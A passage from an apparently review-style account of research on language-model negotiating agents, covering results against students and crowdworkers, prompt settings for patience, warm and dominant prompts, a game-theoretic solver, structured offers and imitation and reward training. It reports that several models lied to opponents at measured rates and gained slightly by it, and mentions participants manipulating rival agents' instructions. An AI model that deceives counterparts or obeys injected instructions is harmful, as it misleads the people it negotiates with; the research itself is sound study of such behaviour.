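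The two sides had to agree on a start date, a division, a city, a salary, a signing bonus and a housing allowance. As in Sehgal and colleagues' job negotiation, both sides could gain by trading terms they valued differently. For example, the candidate had debts and valued a signing bonus, up to a limit, more than the same amount of salary, while the firm particularly wanted the candidate in one division. Zhu and colleagues scored each deal by its surplus over the two sides' outside options, as a percentage of the highest possible surplus. The table shows some of the results.

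| Negotiators | Surplus created, % of maximum | Difference from students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | Significantly higher |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | Significantly higher |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | Significantly higher |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | Not significant |
| Students | 87.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2% | Significantly lower |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | Significantly lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | Significantly lower |
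| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | Significantly lower |

Three of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse, so whether models or people find better contracts depends on the model. The models' averages leave out failed negotiations. Grok 4 failed to produce a valid agreement in two of its 20 attempts, and counting those as zero would reduce its average to 85%.

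The models' scores come from self-play, so they don't show how the models would do against a tougher opponent. Claude Opus 4.5 created less surplus than the students here, but in negotiations with other models over several issues, it took a larger share than any of the other 12 models.

### Students against GPT-5

Zhu and colleagues then had students negotiate against GPT-5 in two exercises. In the first, held during the final lecture, the student tried to sell a small apartment property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. In the second, a take-home assignment, the two sides negotiated seven terms of a senior marketing job, and students played either the recruiter or the candidate. Both exercises had a limit of six rounds and no penalty for delay.

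| | Property sale | Marketing job |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions | 89 | 55 |
| Sessions that ended in a deal | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Deals in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| Students' share of surplus | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5's share of surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |

GPT-5's advantage in the property sale is statistically significant. In half of the sale negotiations analyzed, it had extra software that tracked the other side's interests and planned each round, but it also beat the students when it didn't have the software. In the job negotiation, it always had the software, and the students' slight lead could be due to chance.

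A weakness of the property result is that every student was a seller and GPT-5 was always the buyer, so GPT-5 may have benefited from its role. In other experiments, the role alone had a large effect on the split. For example, sellers took most of the surplus in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, while buyers took most of it in the house sale that Shah and colleagues studied.

GPT-5's results against other models make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In a different price negotiation, over storm debris removal, it played both roles equally often and took 63.1% of the surplus against the other 12 models without the extra software. By this rough comparison, the business students were about as hard to bargain with as the average model in the study.

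The job result is also less clear than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the students did not reliably outperform GPT-5, even after a semester of instruction and coaching on this type of negotiation just before the assignment. But 40 deals are too few to show that the two were equally good. The students completed the assignment on their own time, so they may also have had more time to think, or outside help. The paper calls its findings evidence of "AGI-level performance", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one model's results against students on one course.

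Students may have done better in the second exercise because it rewarded preparation. Coaching in how to trade one term for another helps little when only the price is negotiable. The two exercises differed in several ways, including the students' roles, the setting and the coaching, so this effect cannot be isolated.

Zhu and colleagues also examined how the models behaved in negotiations with other models. These results can suggest what students faced but can't explain why GPT-5 beat them on price. GPT-5's lie rate was 23%, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Grok 4. Lying was often more common when only the price was at stake, perhaps because claims about costs or other offers are hard to check.

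Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. The researchers estimated that a model that always lied would get only about 3 percentage points more than one that never lied. In the debris negotiation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest lie rate, at 50%, but took only 42% of the surplus. More accurate calculation didn't reliably lead to a larger share either. GPT-4.1 had a computation accuracy of 5% across the negotiations between models, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5, but still averaged 48% of the surplus.

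### Online workers against Gemini 1.5 Flash

The largest of these experiments with human opponents is part of GLEE, the benchmark of economic games. Shapira and colleagues recruited 3,405 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had each play against Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. About 1,700 of them bargained over a shrinking sum of money, and others haggled over the price of a product with no penalty for delay.

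The next table compares people with the 13 models in GLEE. Each figure is the difference in percentage points from Gemini 1.5 Flash's result in the same role, statistically adjusted for the rules of the game and the opponent.

| Role | People | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money, opening the bargaining | +6.6 | +1.4 | −6.9 |
| Dividing money, responding first | −17.1 | +2.6 | −1.5 |
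| Selling a product | −26.6 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Buying a product | −14.5 | +5.3 | 0 |

When people divided money, they did better than every model if they made the first offer and worse than every model if they did not. Averaged across the two roles, they did worse than every model, scoring about 5 points less than Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a second type of game, between a buyer and a seller, people came last in both roles. In a third type, where a seller tries to persuade a buyer that a product is good, people did better than every model in both roles.

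People played only against Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the models' scores come from games against all 13 models. The adjustment for this assumes that a given opponent affects every player's score equally, but Shapira and colleagues found that results depended strongly on which two models played each other, so people might have ranked differently against another model.

Rubinstein's first-mover advantage is much too small to explain the gap between the two roles. With equal discount factors of 0.9, for instance, opening is worth only about 5 points more than responding, and the scores already compare people with models in the same role. Shapira and colleagues suggest anchoring as the cause. The correlation between the first offer and the opener's final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person, but only 0.18 when a person opened against a model. They conclude that opening offers influenced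 people more than they influenced models.

The same correlations could arise without any anchoring. If people accepted the first offer more often, the opener's payoff would match that offer exactly in those games, and the correlation would rise. They may accept because haggling isn't worth the trouble, without the offer changing their idea of a good deal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to look only at games that continued past the first offer and check whether people asked for less in their counteroffers when the opening demand was higher.

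People who made the first offer did very well, yet their opening demands correlated only weakly with their payoffs, which is also puzzling. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had usually accepted their first offers, the correlation should have been strong. Their advantage may therefore have come partly from later offers, although the correlation also depends on how much the opening demands varied.

### Patience against a human opponent

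People in the GLEE experiment bargained with Gemini 1.5 Flash under different discount factors, so the data could show whether people who lost less from delay got more from the model. Shapira and colleagues did not report people's results by discount factor, so the published averages don't show whether people took advantage of being able to wait, or whether the model held out longer when it lost less from delay.

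Many people evidently didn't remember the cost of delay. After the bargaining games, Shapira and colleagues asked players to pick their game's inflation rate from four answers, and 22.7% got it wrong. If everyone who didn't know the rate guessed at random, about 30% didn't know it. The researchers removed those who answered incorrectly, so the people in the results probably paid more attention to the inflation rate than the original group.

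The human players also had a reason to settle quickly that was separate from the discount factors and not in the instructions. In one bargaining game, they were nominally dividing $10,000, but the average bonus was 15 cents. Someone who does small jobs online for a living loses working time by haggling, and may sensibly accept a poor offer to finish sooner. A language model does not have this reason to hurry. Some of the people's low scores may therefore reflect the small stakes, and people with more to gain might hold out longer.

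People may be able to get more from an accommodating model than other models can, since human openers did better than all 13 models when dividing money. It's unclear whether they did so by exploiting the model's readiness to agree, because GLEE's opening instructions called the opponent "Bob" and didn't describe how it tended to bargain. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who recognize a concessionary model may start making tougher demands, but the players in their study never faced one. Testing this would require telling some people about the model's habits, or letting them play it repeatedly, and comparing their offers with those of people who had neither the information nor the practice.

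GPT-5's success in the property sale is evidence that a newer model can get good terms from people, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 did so by waiting. It may have opened with a low price, conceded slowly, or convinced students that it would not pay more. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-5's ability to claim a larger share, which describes the outcome without explaining it. Delay carried no penalty, so GPT-5's refusals are also weak evidence of how it would behave if delay were heavily penalized.

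None of these three experiments reports what happens when the cost of delay shifts from the person to the model and nothing else changes. This shift would have its full effect on the split only if people also responded to it, and in earlier experiments without AI, people often responded only weakly to such shifts.

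## Changing the behaviour by instruction, calculation or training

People who delegate a negotiation to an agent can change how it bargains by rewriting its instructions, having an ordinary program calculate its offers, or training the underlying model. If small changes of this kind shift the outcome a lot, the agent's apparent patience may result from its user's choices rather than a trait of the model.

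### Choosing the discount factor

A discount factor describes how much value a bargainer loses by waiting for a deal. An agent's discount factor is a number in its prompt, and it doesn't have to match the user's real one. Agents exchange offers within seconds, while the user's loss from delay depends on things like how long human review and approval take. Liang and Xu call the number in the prompt the agent's strategic patience, and the user's real discount factor economic patience.

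Suppose Anna loses 10% of her gain with every round of delay, so her real discount factor is 0.9. If her agent bargains with a factor of 0.9 and gains $54 in the fourth round, the deal is worth $39 to her. If it bargains with 0.7 and settles for $50 in the second round, the deal is worth $45. Anna does better here by understating her patience. This would not help her if both agents were fully rational, because the deal would close almost at once either way and a higher announced factor would bring her a larger share.

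Liang and Xu tested such settings in their supply negotiations. They gave one side's agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. For each role, they tested 36 combinations of model, level of demand and first proposer, with 15 negotiations at each setting. They valued every outcome at the user's real factor and compared the setting that matched that factor with the best of the three.

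| User's real factor | Agent's role | Combinations where matching was best (of 36) | Average gain from the best setting over matching | Models that did best on average with matching (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 20 | $75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 26 | $18 | 9 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 13 | $41 | 4 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 11 | $67 | 2 |

When delay reduced payoffs only slightly (a real discount factor of 0.9), sellers in all nine models earned the most on average when their prompts stated the real factor. Among buyers, this was true only for GPT-5.2 and the three Gemini models, and the other five earned more when their prompts understated their patience. With a stated factor of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini buyers gained $278 and GPT-5-mini buyers $234, in a game where the greatest possible surplus averaged about $1,560.

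The sellers' results fit the theory, but they don't show that sellers should state their real patience. The highest setting in the test was 0.9, so matching a real factor of 0.9 also meant claiming as much patience as the test allowed. When the real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers with a setting of 0.9 than with 0.7.

Buyers may have gained from understating their patience partly because deals closed sooner. On average, lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 brought agreement forward by 0.3 rounds without changing the split. For a user whose real factor is 0.9, closing that much sooner is worth about 3%, far too little to explain GPT-4o-mini's gain. The best setting also depended on who made the first offer. Buyers with either level of demand earned the most at 0.7 when the seller opened, but low-demand buyers earned the most at 0.9 when they opened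 themselves.

The average gains in the table are probably too high. Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results, so the gain could never be negative. By chance alone, one of the other two settings would beat the matching one in two thirds of the combinations. Their statistical tests show that the number affected earnings, but not that the winning setting would win again. One reason to doubt that it would is that Qwen3-Max, as a buyer, did better with less patience when delay reduced earnings only slightly and with the most patience when delay reduced them a lot, the reverse of what a user would expect.

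The buyer's factor also appeared in the seller's prompt, so the buyer may have earned more because the seller behaved differently. In practice, a counterpart would rarely see what a user had written. Liang and Xu do not establish what would happen if both users chose their agents' settings strategically.

### Warm and dominant agents

Many users will describe how they want their agent to behave, but few are likely to write a discount factor into a prompt. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied behavioural instructions by holding a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then took part in 180,098 negotiations. Liang and Xu give a slightly higher count, 182,812, for the version published in the journal PNAS in 2026.

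Participants could test their prompts before submitting them and received feedback from a preliminary round. In the final round, every agent bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair and over rental and employment contracts with several terms.

GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic, and showing an understanding of the other side's needs without judging them. Dominance meant being assertive, firm or forceful in pursuing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts to check the scores.

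Warmer agents reached deals more often. When failed negotiations are included, they also claimed more value for themselves in price negotiations, and in contract negotiations they earned more points and created more value for the two sides together. But among completed contracts, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and warmth had no significant effect on the value created. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents succeeded by avoiding failed negotiations.

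Dominant agents claimed more value in price negotiations and earned more points in the contracts they completed. They also had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal. It is less clear whether dominance itself caused failures, because the paper states both that dominance increases the risk of no deal and that it had no significant effect on outcomes other than value claimed.

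Noh and Chang's agreeable GPT-4-turbo agents came out ahead in the same way. Neither result shows that adding a friendly sentence to a prompt will raise an agent's earnings. Participants in the competition chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues considered only warmth and dominance in their main analysis, so they can't rule this out. In Anthropic's market for used belongings, asking for an aggressive agent had little measurable effect.

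Some participants also tried to manipulate the opposing agent's instructions, a tactic that has no equivalent between people.

### Letting a formula choose the offers

Users who doubt that a language model can work out what patience is worth can have a program calculate it. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* describes an agent that Hayden Arnold built this way for the GLEE Competition. In games where two sides divide a shrinking sum, his program used Rubinstein's formula if there was no known last round and worked backward from the last round if there was one. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the messages that went with the offers.

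The formula requires both discount factors, but some games hide the opponent's. The program started with ten possible values between 0.5 and 0.99 and treated them as equally likely. After each offer from the opponent, it multiplied the weight on every value by

exp(−(x̂ − x)² / (2σ²))

Here x is the share that the opponent demanded, and x̂ is the share that an opponent with that discount factor should in theory demand. The constant σ, which Arnold set to 0.08, determines how much a mismatch between the two counts. Discount factors that predicted the demand well gained weight relative to the others, and the program used the weighted average as its estimate.

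This method treats a large demand as a sign of patience, though an opponent may demand a lot out of stubbornness or by mistake. In one case, a single demand raised the estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92. If the program's own discount factor is 0.9, the share it claims under Rubinstein's formula then falls from 69% to 47%. Arnold then made the program adjust its estimate more cautiously, especially after the first few offers.

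The formula could also make the program demand the whole sum or nothing when the discount factors were close to 1. Arnold restricted the program's share to between 30% and 70% in games without a known end. He also had the program open with an equal split in some games and accept any positive offer at the last opportunity, so by the end it followed the equilibrium only loosely.

The agent finished 55th of 198 teams across the competition's three types of game. Its rating for dividing money peaked at 1996, just below the median of 2000. Its rating for price negotiations peaked higher, at 2131, but there it used a gradual concession schedule instead of Rubinstein's formula. Calculating the equilibrium share therefore seems to have given it little advantage over the typical entrant.

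Simulations against 11 programmed opponents that Arnold designed suggest why. When dividing money, the agent averaged 0.467 on his scoring scale against an opponent that followed the theory, 0.185 against one meant to resemble a language model, and 0.011 against one that never conceded. When the agent used a fixed assumption about opponents' patience instead of estimating it, the overall average fell only from 0.238 to 0.234.

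The wording of the messages had little influence once a program had chosen the numbers. When the agent proposed a division of money, opponents accepted between 12% and 18% of its offers, depending on which moral value the message appealed to. In price negotiations, the differences between appeals were not statistically significant. The agent chose its appeals partly by how well they had worked before, so even the small difference in how often opponents accepted a division of money may have another cause.

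### Structured offers and automatic checks

Albayaydh and Zhao let the models choose their own offers but restricted the form. Their agents divided the two goods in three versions of the negotiation. In the first, they talked freely. In the second, each offer had to state in a fixed format how much of each good the sender wanted. The third added a program that checked every message before delivering it.

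The program sent back messages that broke the rules, such as an offer that divided up more of a good than existed. If an offer was legal but worse for its sender than the previous one they had made, the program delivered it and flagged it as a possible mistake.

| Model | Version | Deals | Value created in completed deals, % of maximum | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
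| | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The fixed format helped Llama 4 Scout trade one good for the other, which raised the value created by about seven points. Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to the 75% that comes from halving both goods. The improvement in its deal rate is smaller than it looks, because Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations that had apparently failed and found that two had ended in agreements their software hadn't recognized.

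The checks did not reliably improve the average result. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasize that the checks made results more consistent. This is clear for Llama 3.1 8B, but for Llama 4 Scout the drop in standard deviation from 6.6 to 5.8 points could easily be chance, because each version had only 30 negotiations.

These checks can stop an illegal offer but can't distinguish good concessions from bad ones. When only price is at stake, every concession leaves the side that makes it worse off, so a program that flagged such concessions would flag ordinary haggling. Stricter formats can also worsen outcomes. When Liang and Xu removed messages and let their agents exchange only numbers, the agreement rate fell by 2.5 percentage points and the surplus created fell by 2.6 points.

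### Feedback and training by imitation

Teaching a model through feedback in the prompt takes little compute because the model itself doesn't change. Oh and colleagues, who used MERIT feedback in the work that included the camera sales, had already proposed feedback based on utility, or what a deal is worth to the agent, in 2025. Bergemann and colleagues write that this feedback helps models anticipate an opponent's moves, but they argue that a model's existing strategic reasoning limits how much such methods can improve results.

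Bergemann and colleagues instead trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of price negotiation they had used in their tournament.

Bergemann and colleagues first trained the Qwen model to imitate DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 negotiated against itself, and they split each conversation into examples in which Qwen had to reproduce the next move from everything before it. They removed DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning from the earlier turns so that Qwen would base its moves on what an agent can observe.

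The table shows the results of this training and of the reinforcement learning that followed. GPT-4.1 was the opponent in the reinforcement learning, and o3-mini was not used in either stage. For each stage, each row covers 400 negotiations in which a profitable deal was possible. The shares are averages over completed deals.

| Model and role | Opponent | Share before training | Share after imitation | Share after reinforcement | Deals before training | Deals after imitation | Deals after reinforcement |
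|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22% | 41% | 20% | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 11% | 36% | 12% | 67% | 79% | 70% |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 33% | 61% | 32% | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 25% | 65% | 26% | 70% | 57% | 69% |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 23% | 45% | 22% | 97% | 72% | 96% |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 13% | 37% | 13% | 95% | 64% | 94% |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 58% | 40% | 97% | 49% | 99% |
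| 14B seller | o3-mini | 33% | 61% | 38% | 95% | 41% | 96% |

Imitation raised the models' share by 18 to 40 percentage points, but in most cases they closed fewer deals. Whether the higher share is worthwhile depends on how many deals are lost. If missed deals count as zero, the 8B buyer's average share against GPT-4.1 rose from 16% to 35%, while the 14B seller's fell from 38% to 29%.

The models also won larger shares against unfamiliar opponents. The imitation examples came only from DeepSeek-R1, so both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini were new to the models at this stage. The gains also extended across prices. Against o3-mini, the 8B buyer's share rose from 1.8% to 31.5% in the fifth of negotiations where its reservation price was lowest. The buyer had apparently learned to adjust its bargaining to an item's value instead of memorizing particular prices.

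### Training by reward

For the reinforcement learning, the Qwen model negotiated against GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. It played each combination of item and reservation prices eight times, and each attempt earned a reward:

R = 0.5 · parsing + 0.5 · execution + 0.5 · consistency + surplus share

Each component ranges from 0 to 1. The first two components reward the model for commands that have the right format and run without errors. The consistency score falls if the model accepts an offer worse than one it refused earlier, or proposes terms worse than those its opponent has already rejected. The surplus share is zero if there is no deal.

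The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group of eight:

advantage = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Training then makes the moves from above-average attempts more likely and those from below-average attempts less likely. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the behaviour it had after imitation training. Suppose seven attempts end with a small gain and one fails because the model refused a poor offer. If the attempts are otherwise alike, the failed one has the lowest reward, so training discourages that refusal.

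This reward does not penalise delay. An agreement in the tenth round earns as much as the same agreement in the first, so the model has no chance to learn how a discount factor should affect the split. A loss-making deal also earns zero for surplus, the same as walking away.

After reinforcement learning, the models' shares returned almost exactly to where they had been before any training. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, saying that it trains a model to close deals, while imitation trains it to hold out for good terms. Consistent with this explanation, the 14B seller's average share against GPT-4.1, counting missed deals as zero, rose from 29% after imitation to 40% after reinforcement learning.

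A preference for closing deals can't explain the results of the 8B buyer, which closed fewer deals against GPT-4.1 than after imitation and got half the share in those it did close. The models also ended up oddly close to their original results, even though the method penalized them for moving away from what imitation had taught. Bergemann and colleagues did not try another reward, so the cause remains uncertain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' reward did make Qwen3-8B a much tougher bargainer, though they measured this only against an untrained copy.

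Imitation had made the 8B seller better at walking away, but reinforcement learning also undid this improvement. When no price could benefit both sides, the seller originally accepted a loss in 4% of its negotiations with o3-mini. Imitation reduced this to 0.25%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 6.5%. The 14B seller never accepted a loss in more than 0.25% of such negotiations with either opponent.

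The published results for the trained models cover shares, deals and losses, but not concession rates or the number of rounds, so we can't tell whether a trained model conceded later or only earned more. After imitation training, the models won larger shares but failed to reach a deal more often. This suggests that they held out for better terms, though more extreme opening offers could have had the same effect. Reinforcement learning probably made them settle sooner. At the start of that stage, about 3% of negotiations grew too long for the training system to handle, and Bergemann and colleagues report that this became rarer as the model learned to finish in fewer rounds.
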